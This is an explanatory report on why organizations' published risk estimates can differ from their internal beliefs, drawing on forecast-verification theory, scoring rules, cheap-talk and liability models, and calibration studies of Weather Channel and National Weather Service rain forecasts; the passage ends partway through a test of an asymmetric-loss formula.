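# Gaps between organizations' published risk estimates and their internal beliefs

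## What counts as a gap between a published estimate and an internal belief

Organizations sometimes publish risk estimates that their own people do not believe. For example, a weather forecaster may study the morning's data, conclude that the chance of rain is 5%, and tell the public 20%. These figures resemble the Weather Channel's record in the United States. When it gave a 20% chance of rain, rain fell only about 5% of the time, according to an article by the statistician Nate Silver that Curry excerpts in *the weatherman is not a moron* (2012). Outsiders also want to know whether the people who publish cost estimates for tunnels believe them and, more recently, whether AI developers believe what they report, in numbers or in words, about the catastrophic risk from their own models.

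The 20% in the example is a *published estimate*, which is the risk figure, rating or wording an organization gives to outsiders. The 5% is a *private judgement*, which is what a person inside the organization would say the risk is if nothing depended on the answer. A *gap* is a difference between a published estimate and a private judgement about the same event, period and conditions.

That last condition is easy to overlook. A blogger at Econlib (2014) noticed that the Weather Channel gave Oakton, Virginia, a 60% chance of rain for the day but a 70% chance for the 7 p.m. hour. The numbers seem to contradict each other, since rain cannot be less likely over a whole day than in one of its hours. Some readers suggested that the channel updated its hourly forecasts more often than its daily ones. If so, the numbers were based on different information and nobody had misstated anything. A published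 estimate and one in an internal memo can differ for the same reason.

This report uses *shading* to mean moving a published number away from private judgement, and *hedging* to mean choosing broad or vague wording for protection, which may leave the number unchanged. Meteorologists use "hedging" more broadly. *The impenetrable hedge* (Jolliffe, 2008) applies it to any case in which a forecaster's judgement and forecast differ.

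### Consistency, quality and value

The usual starting point is the meteorologist Allan Murphy's essay *What is a good forecast?* (1993), which distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good. *Consistency* is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's judgement. *Quality* is the match between the forecast and what then happened. *Value* is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions. In these terms, a gap is a failure of consistency, whatever the forecast's quality or value.

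A forecast can have high quality and almost no value. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a group of meteorologists, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The guide also says that forecasters may be justified in deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, when a miss would have very serious consequences. So a gap between what forecasters publish and what they believe does not necessarily harm the people who rely on the forecast. But over-forecasting without saying so causes problems because a miss affects some users more than others, and an airline that already adds its own margin of caution will unknowingly add it on top of the forecasters' margin.

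Murphy's idea of inconsistency includes leaving out uncertainty as well as altering numbers. In a passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (2002), Murphy called the habit of ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency". A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely but announces "rain today" has in effect published a probability of 100%. The forecaster may not have meant to mislead anyone, because the format had no room for a probability.

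Consistency is the hardest of these qualities to check from outside. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, examined 590 high-temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City. They did not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgements, which they said is typically the case. The local National Weather Service office's forecasts were about half a degree Fahrenheit too warm on average, but the forecasters may have believed every one of them. Because consistency is entirely under the forecaster's control, most of the evidence about it is indirect.

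### Calibration

The most common indirect evidence is a record of past forecasts. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen (meteorologists also call it reliability). If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on 100 different days, about 20 of those days will be wet. If the days are independent, luck alone would typically move the count by about four in either direction, so 17 or 23 wet days would be no cause for concern, but five would be far outside that range.

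Small samples are much less informative. Over ten such days, the expected number of wet days is two, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see one or none more than a third of the time. For an event that has never happened, there is no record to check.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of 100 days and an 80% chance on each of another 100, and it rains on five days in the first group and 95 in the second. The average forecast is 50% and it rained on 50% of the days, but the forecaster is badly calibrated at both levels.

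Even a long record measures quality, though, and a gap concerns consistency. Four imaginary forecasters, who each publish 20% on 100 days, show the difference:

| Forecaster | Private judgement | Published estimate | Wet days in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and calibrated | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| Honest and wrong | 20% | 20% | 5 |
| Shading upward | 5% | 20% | 5 |
| Shading upward, right by accident | 5% | 20% | 20 |

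An outsider sees only the last two columns, where the forecaster who is honest but wrong has the same record as the one who publishes estimates higher than they believe. The forecaster in the bottom row has a perfect record despite a gap of 15 percentage points. Poor calibration is therefore a reason to suspect a gap, but confirming one requires other evidence of what the forecaster believed.

### Error, optimism and deliberate alteration

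Much of the thinking on how to separate honest from dishonest error comes from research on construction projects, where cost forecasts are often badly wrong and nearly always in the same direction. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) sorts the causes of forecasting error into bad luck, honest delusion and deliberate deception.

An honest estimate can turn out wrong through bad luck. For example, an engineer may make a sound estimate, but the cost doubles because the crew hits rock that no survey could have found.

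Optimism is also honest, but it skews estimates in one direction. In one set of experiments that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, psychologists asked students for realistic predictions of when they would finish their honors theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% of them overran. They had no project to sell, and their private judgement was itself too optimistic, so by the definition above there was no gap. Bent Flyvbjerg's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) calls optimism bias self-deception, which fits because the estimate was wrong before anyone published it.

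Deliberate alteration happens afterwards, and the Sydney Opera House may be the most spectacular case. The initial public budget was 7 million Australian dollars and the building cost 102 million, an overrun of about 1,400%. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, told Flyvbjerg that politicians had published a budget one eighth of the real one to win approval. If that is right, the real budget was about 56 million and the true overrun a little under 100%. Most of the published overrun would then come from shading, and the rest from an ordinary forecasting error of roughly a factor of two. The Utzon family had reason to give this account, since the architect took the blame at the time. But Bob Carr, a later premier of New South Wales, gave it some support when he recounted that the premier of the day had ordered enough progress on the site that no successor could stop the project.

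Without testimony of this kind, it is very hard to tell optimism from deliberate alteration, because both produce the same overruns. Flyvbjerg and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued about this in 2003, as Flyvbjerg recalls in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021). Flyvbjerg thought that decades of consistent overruns pointed to deception, since experts who were merely optimistic should have learned from their mistakes. Kahneman and a co-author replied that there were several reasons to doubt that experts learn in this way. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that both optimism and deception cause overruns, and that deception matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise.

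Asking forecasters why their estimates were wrong is of limited help in identifying a gap. In surveys they name deliberate misstatement as a main cause of inaccurate forecasts and don't mention optimism. However, psychologists would expect that answer even if optimism were common, because optimistic people are unaware of their bias. Forecasters' admissions of misstatement are better evidence than their silence about optimism. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who once asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". This account is second-hand, but it describes a gap because the engineer had one number in mind and supplied another.

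An engineer who has needed low risk estimates for twenty years may come to believe them. The gap between the published estimate and the internal belief has then closed, but the estimates are still just as wrong. Showing that an organization believes what it publishes is therefore no evidence that the estimate is accurate.

### What an organization believes

The private judgements discussed so far have each belonged to one person, but a company may have thousands of employees. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, argues that a sentence such as "the company believes this product is safe" is badly ambiguous because it doesn't specify whose views count, whether to count their conclusions or their reasons, or how large a share must agree. Pettigrew recommends that we stop using such sentences. To find gaps, though, it may be enough to specify which meaning we intend,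 and three meanings are reasonable.

An organization's internal belief could mean the spread of opinion among its staff. This is the closest to private judgement, because it consists of what individuals think. But it includes the opinions of people who know nothing about the risk, and it may not reduce to a sensible number. If half the staff put a risk at 1% and half at 30%, the average is 15.5%, which nobody believes.

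Another candidate for the internal belief is the working figure, which the organization uses in its own decisions, such as setting a budget or a safety margin. People tend to be careful with these figures because they bear the consequences of mistakes. But a working figure may be deliberately cautious. An engineer can plan for a 10% chance of failure while thinking the real chance is 2%.

The remaining candidate is the leadership's view. Leaders usually approve what the organization publishes, so their beliefs bear most directly on whether it is being honest. But they may know less than the staff or disagree with them. During the Apollo program, according to Flyvbjerg, NASA's cost engineers estimated $10 billion, and the agency's leadership told them they were wrong to assume that everything would work. The engineers raised their estimate to $13 billion. The leadership then took $20 billion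 to Congress, which shocked the engineers, and the program came in on budget. The published figure was $7 billion higher than the engineers' estimate, but there was probably no gap between it and the leadership's view.

An organization's official position doesn't count as its internal belief, for a reason that the philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives in *Group belief*, published by Oxford University Press. In her lightly fictionalized example, every director of the tobacco company Philip Morris believes that smoking causes disease, but together they adopt the official position that it does not. If the position they jointly accepted counts as the company's belief, the company is sincere when it advertises cigarettes as harmless. On that account, no organization could lie, and there could be no gap between what it publishes and what it believes.

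The choice among candidates matters partly because they can lead to different answers, even when everyone is honest and reasons correctly. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows why. In one of its examples, three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

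| Question | Employee A | Employee B | Employee C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the guard be effective? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we give up the pay rise? | No | No | No | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but all three employees reject the conclusion that the premises support. The group buys the guard if it votes on the premises and lets the conclusion follow, but not if it votes on the conclusion directly. List and Pettit prove that the problem affects any voting procedure that shares certain basic features with majority rule.

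Their result concerns yes-or-no judgements, but a similar split is easy to produce with probabilities. Suppose an accident requires a fault to occur and a safeguard then to fail. One analyst puts those chances at 90% and 10%, a second at 10% and 90%, and a third at 50% and 50%. Their own estimates of an accident are 9%, 9% and 25%, which average about 14%. A manager who instead averages their estimates for each step gets 50% for both, which gives a 25% chance of an accident. The company could publish 14% while its safety team worked with 25%, and both numbers would be faithful summaries of the same three analysts' views. Anyone who accuses a company of publishing one number and believing another therefore has to specify whose belief they mean and how they worked it out.

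When a gap is real, someone had a reason to create it, often audience reaction, legal liability or regulatory signalling. Audience reaction is the simplest. Silver notes in the article that Curry excerpts that people shrug off a dry day after a forecast of rain but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Legal liability makes organizations fear that candid statements could hurt them in court. In a 1970 letter quoted in the magazine Reason, the tobacco defense lawyer David R. Hardy warned that industry scientists' talk of "the search for a safer cigarette" endangered the defense of smoking lawsuits. Regulatory signalling means stating a risk in a way meant to influence regulators, and it can push the published estimate up or down depending on which rules the organization wants.

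## Theory: why a forecaster publishes a number it does not believe

Publishing a forecast can bring the forecaster a bonus, complaints or a lawsuit. Whether forecasters do best by publishing what they privately believe depends on how these consequences vary with the published number and the outcome. Statisticians and economists have worked this out for several kinds of incentive, starting with one that makes honesty the best choice.

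### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty or a reward. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed one of the best known in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worried that graded forecasters were "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. His rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0.

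Suppose a forecaster's private judgement is p and the published estimate is q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects an average penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the weather is. The other term, (q − p)², is the squared gap between the published probability q and the believed probability p, and it is zero only when the two are equal. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5% expects a penalty of 0.0475 for publishing 5% and 0.07 for publishing 20%.

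Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters can't expect to do better by publishing something other than their private judgement, and *strictly proper* if they can expect any other number to do worse. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. For example, an employer might penalize forecasters by the distance between forecast and outcome, rather than by its square. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* shows that forecasters then minimize their expected penalty by publishing 0% whenever they think rain is less likely than not, and 100% whenever they think it is more likely. Someone who believes 5% would expect a penalty of 0.095 for publishing 5% but only 0.05 for publishing 0%.

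A forecaster who is penalized more for a missed storm than for a false alarm may still have no reason to shade the forecast. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a general recipe for proper rules, many of which treat the two errors unequally. Suppose the penalty is 2(1 − q)³ if it rains and 3q² − 2q³ if it stays dry. A forecaster who rules out rain and is wrong pays 2, while one who promises rain and is wrong pays only 1. The best number to publish is still p, because when q equals p, the effects of a small change in q on the two penalties cancel out once each is weighted by its probability. An employer could design such a rule, but the public's anger at wrong forecasts is unlikely to follow one.

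### When one mistake costs more than the other

A more natural assumption is that the public minds both kinds of error, but multiplies its anger when rain comes as a surprise. Suppose that rain costs the forecaster a(1 − q)² and a dry day costs bq², with a larger than b. This is a case of asymmetric loss, meaning that erring in one direction costs the forecaster more than erring in the other. The expected cost is

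p·a(1 − q)² + (1 − p)·bq²

To find the cheapest q, take the derivative with respect to q and set it to zero:

−2pa(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)bq = 0

Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = (a/b) × p/(1 − p)

The fractions on either side are odds, so the forecaster multiplies its honest odds of rain by a/b. If a/b is 4.75, a private judgement of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, which become 1 to 4, or 20%. With b set to 1, publishing 20% instead of 5% lowers the expected loss from about 0.217 to 0.19, a reduction of about 12%.

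| Private judgement | Published estimate when a/b = 4.75 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 5% | 4 |
| 5% | 20% | 15 |
| 20% | about 54% | 34 |
| 60% | about 88% | 28 |
| 90% | about 98% | 8 |

The gap is widest when the private judgement is around 31% and shrinks to nothing at 0% and 100%, because a forecaster who is certain has no error to guard against. The ratio of 4.75 was calculated from the Weather Channel's record at 20%, so the match there is not evidence for the model. A real test would be whether the same ratio fits the channel's other forecasts. If forecasters inflate small chances of rain heavily but report a 60% chance unchanged, then either the public's anger follows a different pattern from the one assumed here or the gap has another cause.

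### What the audience can work out

Shading does not mislead readers who know a/b, because they can divide the published odds by that ratio to recover the forecaster's private judgement. A published 20% has odds of 1 to 4, and dividing by an a/b of 4.75 gives 1 to 19, or 5%. Readers who thought the ratio was 2 would wrongly conclude that the forecaster believed 11%.

Once audiences make this correction, they misread honest forecasts. If one forecaster at a station known for shading publishes a sincere 5%, viewers who divide by 4.75 will think the chance of rain is about 1%. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) finds the same problem in a more general model, in which a sender wants to seem to have a higher value than it has, and bigger lies carry bigger penalties. The sender nearly always exaggerates and the receiver discounts what it hears, so the sender incurs the penalty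 without systematically deceiving anyone. If the sender told the truth, the receiver would discount that too and underestimate the sender's value.

The correction also fails when forecasters merge several private judgements into one published number, so merging does more lasting damage to the audience's information than steady shading does. Suppose the forecaster in the table rounds to the nearest 10%. Every private judgement above 80% then comes out as 100%, and the audience cannot tell whether the forecaster believed 82% or 99%. At best, it can work out the average belief behind all the forecasts of 100%. Kartik finds merging at the top of the scale even without rounding. Senders cannot exaggerate beyond the top, so those with quite different high values end up making the same claim.

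### Reputation and contests

Economic forecasters and stock analysts care whether clients think they are good at their jobs. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compare two ways this concern could distort what they publish. In both, forecasters share some public information and each also has private evidence.

Suppose public information points to economic growth of 2% next year, while an analyst's private evidence points to 4%. If the two are equally reliable, the analyst's honest forecast is 3%, halfway between them. Clients will later see the true growth rate, and will think more highly of the analyst if the private evidence turns out to have been close to it.

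If clients assume that the analyst is honest, they will infer from a forecast of 3% that the analyst had evidence of 4%. But the analyst's best guess at the truth is 3%, so the analyst expects evidence of 4% to look poor in hindsight. Publishing 2.5% would lead clients to infer evidence of 3% instead, which the analyst expects to look better. In general, if an honest forecast gives private evidence a weight of w, the shaded forecast gives it a weight of w². Concern for reputation therefore pulls the forecast towards what everyone already expected, which is usually close to the consensus.

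However, analysts gain from shading only if clients take their forecasts at face value. Clients who know about the shading can work backwards from 2.5% to the original 4%. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that there is then no equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behavior) where forecasts fully reveal the evidence. Analysts who want to look like good forecasters become vague instead. In one equilibrium they reveal only whether their evidence is above or below the public expectation. If the public information and the private evidence each have a standard deviation of one percentage point, "above" amounts to a forecast of about 2.6% and "below" to about 1.4%. These forecasts are correct on average, so the analysts aren't shading. But the forecasts are worse, because an analyst whose evidence points to 4% now publishes the same thing as one whose evidence points to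 2.1%.

The incentive to shade a forecast disappears if there is no public information to rely on. A laboratory experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, gives this some support. People who wanted to seem well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, although they also behaved in ways that standard theory does not predict.

A contest has the opposite effect. The Wall Street Journal has run a forecasting survey twice a year and typically rewarded the most accurate forecaster with a write-up. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of such a contest, a large number of forecasters compete and those who are exactly right share the prize. Forecasts cluster around the public expectation of 2%, so anyone who wins with a number near 2% shares the prize with many others. If the analyst publishes a number slightly above 3%, the chance of being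 right barely falls, but noticeably fewer rivals choose the same number. In equilibrium, the weight on private evidence rises from 0.5 to about 0.62 and the analyst publishes about 3.2%. As with steady shading of rain forecasts, a reader who knows the rules of the contest can undo the exaggeration.

The two theories predict opposite errors. Unusually high forecasts should turn out too low if analysts shade towards the consensus, and too high if they exaggerate to win contests. Most of the studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen review point to exaggeration, and the better-designed ones find it clearly in analysts' forecasts of company earnings. Other researchers have questioned whether the exaggeration is statistically significant, because forecasters tend to miss in the same direction in the same year, which leaves fewer independent errors than there seem to be.

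Even if forecasts were clearly exaggerated, that wouldn't prove that contests were the cause. Good analysts have better evidence, so they depart from the consensus more often. This gives any analyst who is confident of being good a reason to depart from it further. An analyst who honestly overrates their own evidence would also produce exaggerated forecasts, but those forecasts would match what the analyst believes.

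Both theories also assume that everyone eventually learns the outcome. Growth figures are published every year, but nobody can score a single estimate of a disaster that may not happen for a century. The theories therefore have little direct bearing on people who make such estimates, who may care more about what readers will do in response.

### Senders with a known interest

A company that estimates the danger of its own product usually cares what readers will do. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The message itself doesn't change either party's payoff, the receiver can't check it, and the receiver knows what the sender wants.

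An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through a simple version that can be adapted to risk. Suppose the severity of a hazard is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A safety agency wants its level of precaution to equal the severity. Its adviser knows the severity but always wants 0.1 more precaution than the agency does. If the agency believed whatever it heard, an adviser who knew the severity was 0.3 would report 0.4. The agency can anticipate this, so it cannot trust exact numbers.

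The agency can still believe a vaguer report. Suppose the adviser says "low" when the severity is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The agency responds to "low" with precaution of 0.15, the middle of that range, and to "high" with 0.65. When the severity is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants precaution of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no preference between them. It prefers to say "low" when the severity is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. This only works if "high" covers 70% of the scale. If it covered less, then for severities just below the cutoff the response to "high" would be closer to what the adviser wants than the response to "low", and the adviser would be tempted to exaggerate.

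The further apart the two sides' interests are, the less they can communicate. If the adviser wants a precaution level higher than the agency's by an amount β, the dividing line between two categories falls at 1/2 − 2β. Dean (2017), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, derives a condition for more than two categories. It implies that the maximum number of categories is the largest whole number N for which 2βN(N − 1) is less than 1. An adviser with a bias of 0.01 can use up to seven categories, one with a bias of 0.05 can use up to three, and one with a bias of 0.25 or more can convey nothing. The category labels don't matter, and Dean points out that the adviser could use the names of football teams.

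Companies usually want less precaution than a regulator does, which reverses the example. With a bias of 0.1 in that direction, "low" covers 0 to 0.7 and "high" covers only 0.7 to 1. A company known to want light rules therefore tells the regulator more by admitting to a serious risk than by denying one. This fits the common intuition that statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight.

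In these examples the adviser's words are true and the agency isn't fooled, so vague language from an interested party doesn't necessarily indicate a gap. A skeptical reader might not believe anything more precise. But a vague message may also be uninformative, since there is always an equilibrium in which the sender's message is unrelated to what it knows and the receiver ignores it.

### Liability

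A court may punish a company for failing to warn of a danger, but it may also treat a high written estimate as proof that the company foresaw the harm. The law on both points is complicated, but a simple model shows the combined effect of the two pressures.

Suppose a company privately thinks a hazard has a probability p of injuring someone, and that any injury will lead to a lawsuit. If the company never mentioned the hazard, it pays F in the lawsuit. If it published an estimate of q, it pays Kq, because a higher estimate is stronger evidence that it foresaw the injury. If q was lower than p, the lawsuit also exposes internal memos, and the company pays a further M(p − q) for misstating the risk. Mentioning the hazard also costs a small amount c, whether or not anyone is hurt, because it puts off a few customers.

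| What the company publishes | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | pF |
| A warning in words | c |
| A warning with the honest estimate | c + Kp² |
| A warning with a lower estimate, q | c + p[Kq + M(p − q)] |

A warning in words is always cheaper than a warning with a number, because words alone satisfy the duty to warn and a number only gives the other side more evidence. (Overstating the risk costs the company even more than an honest estimate, since Kq rises with q.) Words are also cheaper than silence whenever p is greater than c/F. If a mention costs $1,000 and a failure to warn costs $100 million, the company should mention every hazard with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an injury.

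The model therefore predicts long warnings without numbers, which are a form of hedging rather than shading. Such a warning can be accurate in every line and still be nearly useless for judging risk, because a reader can't tell a hazard with a 1 in 100,000 chance from one with a 1 in 10 chance.

The weakest assumption in the model is that publishing a number brings no benefit. Suppose instead that publishing an estimate is worth v to the company because customers or regulators value it. The company then gains from publishing an honest number if Kp² is less than v. If K is $100 million and v is $10,000, it will publish its estimates for risks below 1% and withhold the rest. The published estimates will make the company's products look safer than they are, even though each one is honest.

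Readers who know that a company has an estimate might reasonably take its silence as bad news, which would put pressure on the company to publish. But a company can avoid that pressure by never asking anyone to make an estimate. If companies do this, liability affects what they write down internally as well as what they publish, and the absence of a damning memo is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems.

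### Regulatory signalling

In regulatory signalling, whether a company overstates or understates a risk depends on whom the regulation would hurt. Complying with a strict safety rule costs a company money, but it may cost its rivals more. A large firm with a compliance department might welcome a rule that would drive smaller competitors out of the market. Critics have accused AI developers both of playing down risks to avoid rules and of playing them up to burden rivals.

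Both motives fit into one equation. Let N be what the rule is worth to the company, meaning its gain from the burden on rivals minus its own cost of compliance. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of the rule passing equals the published estimate q, and that misstating the risk costs the company k(q − p)² in lost credibility and possible penalties. The company then chooses q to maximize

Nq − k(q − p)²

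and the best choice is

q = p + N/2k

A hypothetical company believes the risk is 10%, and k is $300 million. If complying would cost $50 million and the burden on rivals is worth $20 million, N is −$30 million and the company publishes 5%. If the burden on rivals is worth $80 million instead, N is +$30 million and the company publishes 15%, even though its evidence and private judgement are the same.

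A researcher could look for published estimates that change when a new rule is proposed, without new evidence about the risk. Among companies with the same evidence, those that the rule would help should publish higher estimates. Stronger checks on accuracy raise k and shrink the gap. A regulator who knows N can correct for the shading, as the audience for a rain forecast can, but outsiders rarely know how much a rule is worth to a company. They may not even know whether N is positive or negative, and so which way to correct.

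### What each pressure should look like in data

Most organizations face several of these pressures at once. For this reason, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combine reputation, contests and bias in a single model. Opposite pressures can cancel out. A company that raises its estimate to avoid blame and lowers it to avoid regulation might publish what it believes, so an accurate record does not show that the incentives were harmless. The table shows what to expect when one pressure dominates.

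| Pressure | Predicted direction | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error scoring | None | No gap; errors unrelated to the forecast |
| Misses cost more than false alarms | Up | Events happen less often than stated, with the widest gap at middling probabilities |
| Reputation, with a trusting audience | Towards the consensus | Unusually high forecasts prove too low, and unusually low ones too high |
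| Reputation, with an audience that expects shading | None, but less detail | Few distinct values, correct on average |
| Winner-takes-all contest | Away from the consensus | Unusually high forecasts prove too high, and unusually low ones too low |
| Known interest in the reader's decision, with free talk | None once readers adjust, but less detail | A few broad categories, and fewer as interests diverge |
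| Legal liability | Towards words without numbers | Long lists of hazards; any numbers given are mostly for small risks |
| A rule that would hurt the company more than it helps | Down | Estimates fall when the rule is under discussion, without new evidence |
| A rule that would hurt rivals enough to benefit the company | Up | Estimates rise when the rule is under discussion, without new evidence |

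## Evidence from checking rain forecasts against the weather

Rain forecasts are among the easiest published risk estimates to check. Forecasters issue them every day for thousands of places and learn within hours whether it rained. Anyone who saves enough forecasts can work out how often rain followed each stated probability. American researchers have done this for commercial forecasters several times since the 1990s. Their best-known finding is the *wet bias*, the tendency of commercial forecasts to overstate the chance of rain.

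### The Weather Channel, 2004 to 2006

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, chose one city in each state and saved the channel's online forecasts for it every day from 2 November 2004 to 16 January 2006. Each day's forecasts covered that day and the next nine. They compared these forecasts with hourly records from a nearby weather station. They dropped eight cities whose stations were too far away or at too different an altitude, which left 42 cities and 169,163 forecasts.

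Each forecast covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. The channel estimated the probability of rain for every hour and published the highest. This method alone should make forecasts too low, because the chance of rain at some point in twelve hours is at least as high as the chance in the single most likely hour. But the forecasts were too high. The average same-day forecast was 23.2%, and it rained 18.0% of the time.

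The problem was in the low forecasts. The channel gave a 20% same-day chance of rain 4,930 times, more often than any other number. It rained about 270 of those times (5.5%), when calibrated forecasts would have been followed by rain about 990 times. If the forecasts were calibrated and independent, the rate would fall between about 18.5% and 21.5% in 99 cases out of 100. They aren't independent, since one storm can bring rain to several cities, but the miss is about ten times that margin.

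Same-day forecasts of 10% and 30% also failed Bickel and Kim's test of calibration. Those from 40% to 90% passed, and Bickel and Kim concluded that users could take them at face value. (Forecasts of 0% and 100% failed, but a single wrong forecast is enough to fail at either extreme.) Same-day forecasts were more biased in summer, averaging 8.6 percentage points too high from April to September, compared with 2.9 points in the rest of the year.

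Some of the same-day excess may come from the method. In the eastern cities, Bickel and Kim counted only rain that fell after the channel had prepared the forecast, so they would exaggerate the bias if the channel hadn't accounted for the dry hours that had already passed. But the day-ahead forecasts, which don't have this problem, were also too high at the low end. Their average excess was 3.4 points, compared with 5.2 for the same-day forecasts.

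The channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain for days further ahead. Eight days out, it published a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. In its same-day forecasts, a 50% chance was more common than a 60% chance.

### Three forecasters, 2008 to 2010

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) repeated the exercise with 12.8 million forecasts for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. It added the National Weather Service, a government agency, and CustomWeather, a company that sells forecasts to other businesses. On average, all three forecasters predicted slightly too little rain.

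| Forecaster | Days ahead | Forecasts | Average error, October–March | Average error, April–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | 1–3 | 1.4 million | −3.2 points | −4.5 points |
| The Weather Channel | 1–9 | 4.5 million | −0.8 points | −1.2 points |
| CustomWeather | 1–14 | 6.9 million | −1.3 points | −3.7 points |

The Weather Service probably understated the chance of rain by less than these results suggest. Its website showed nothing when the chance was 0%, and usually nothing when it was 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%. Blanks don't explain CustomWeather's error. Its day-ahead summer forecasts were 6.4 percentage points too low on average, the largest average error in the study, so selling forecasts doesn't automatically lead a company to overstate the chance of rain.

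The Weather Channel's average error is small because large errors in both directions offset each other. *What's the chance of rain?*, a set of regional tables drawn from the same study, shows how often it rained after each forecast. The ranges below span the lowest to highest warm-season figures across seven regions: the West, Northeast, Central, Southeast, South, Southwest and East North Central.

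| The Weather Channel's forecast | How often it rained, one day ahead | How often it rained, eight days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1–3% | 2–19% |
| 10% | 2–5% | 7–24% |
| 20% | 7–12% | 9–28% |
| 30% | 26–31% | 17–27% |
| 40% | 42–52% | 21–32% |
| 50% | 53–64% | 21–33% |
| 60% | 58–73% | 27–38% |
| 70% | 73–87% | too few forecasts |
| 80% | 71–95% | too few forecasts |
| 90% | 84–94% | too few forecasts |

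One-day-ahead forecasts still had a wet bias at 10% and 20%, with rain falling about half as often as stated. The 5.5% figure from 2004–06 was for same-day forecasts, which the later study left out, so comparing the two does not show that the bias shrank.

Day-ahead forecasts of 40% or more tended to be too low from both the channel and the Weather Service. Bickel and colleagues attributed some of the Weather Service's error to rounding. A published 40% may stand for any judgement between 40% and 50%, in which case 45% would be a better reading. The Weather Service's lowest forecasts were much better than the channel's. Its day-ahead forecasts of 10% were well calibrated, and those of 20% very nearly so.

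The Weather Service was also more accurate overall. Its day-ahead winter forecasts had a squared error 47% smaller than always quoting the average frequency of rain would give, compared with 42% smaller for the channel. The comparison slightly favors the Weather Service in western states, where its forecasts covered an earlier part of the day, but it was also more accurate in the Northeast, where both sets of forecasts covered the same hours.

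These records end in October 2010, so they are weak evidence about the forecasts on today's phones.

### Local television

The figures usually quoted for local television come from Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), which Gizmodo's *Why Do We Force Weather Forecasters to Lie to Us?* summarizes. When local stations gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained 10% of the time, and when they gave 80%, it rained 70%. They overstated high chances as well as low ones, unlike the Weather Channel.

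There is little research on local stations' forecasts. One study began as a fifth-grader's homework in northwest Missouri. According to The World's *bad weather* (2013), Stefanie Eggleston and her father recorded the 10 p.m. news on every local network for seven months, along with the National Weather Service's forecasts, and found the forecasters less accurate than people might think. They posted the results in April 2008. The study was careful for a school project, but it covered only one television market over a short period.

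An older study of another market found the opposite bias. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, recorded forecasts in Oklahoma City from January 1994 to March 1995. Only two of the four media sources gave numerical chances of rain, and both set them too low. It rained on about 12% of the days for which they had forecast 0%. For forecasts made a week ahead, the figure was 20% for both, and for one of them it rained more often after forecasts of 0% than after forecasts of 20%.

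Brooks and colleagues couldn't score the other two media sources, which offered viewers phrases such as "kind of crummy" and "maybe, even rain". These forecasts were so hedged that no weather could prove them wrong.

### Testing the loss formula

If the simple formula for asymmetric loss is right, the Weather Channel should have multiplied its honest odds of rain by the same ratio in every forecast. In 2004–06, rain followed 5.5% of its same-day forecasts of 20%, which implies a ratio of about 4.3. Its other forecasts should then imply about the same ratio.

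| Same-day forecast | How often it rained | What the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5% | 5.5% (used to set the ratio) |
| 40% | 36–44% | 13% |
| 60% | 55–65% | 26% |
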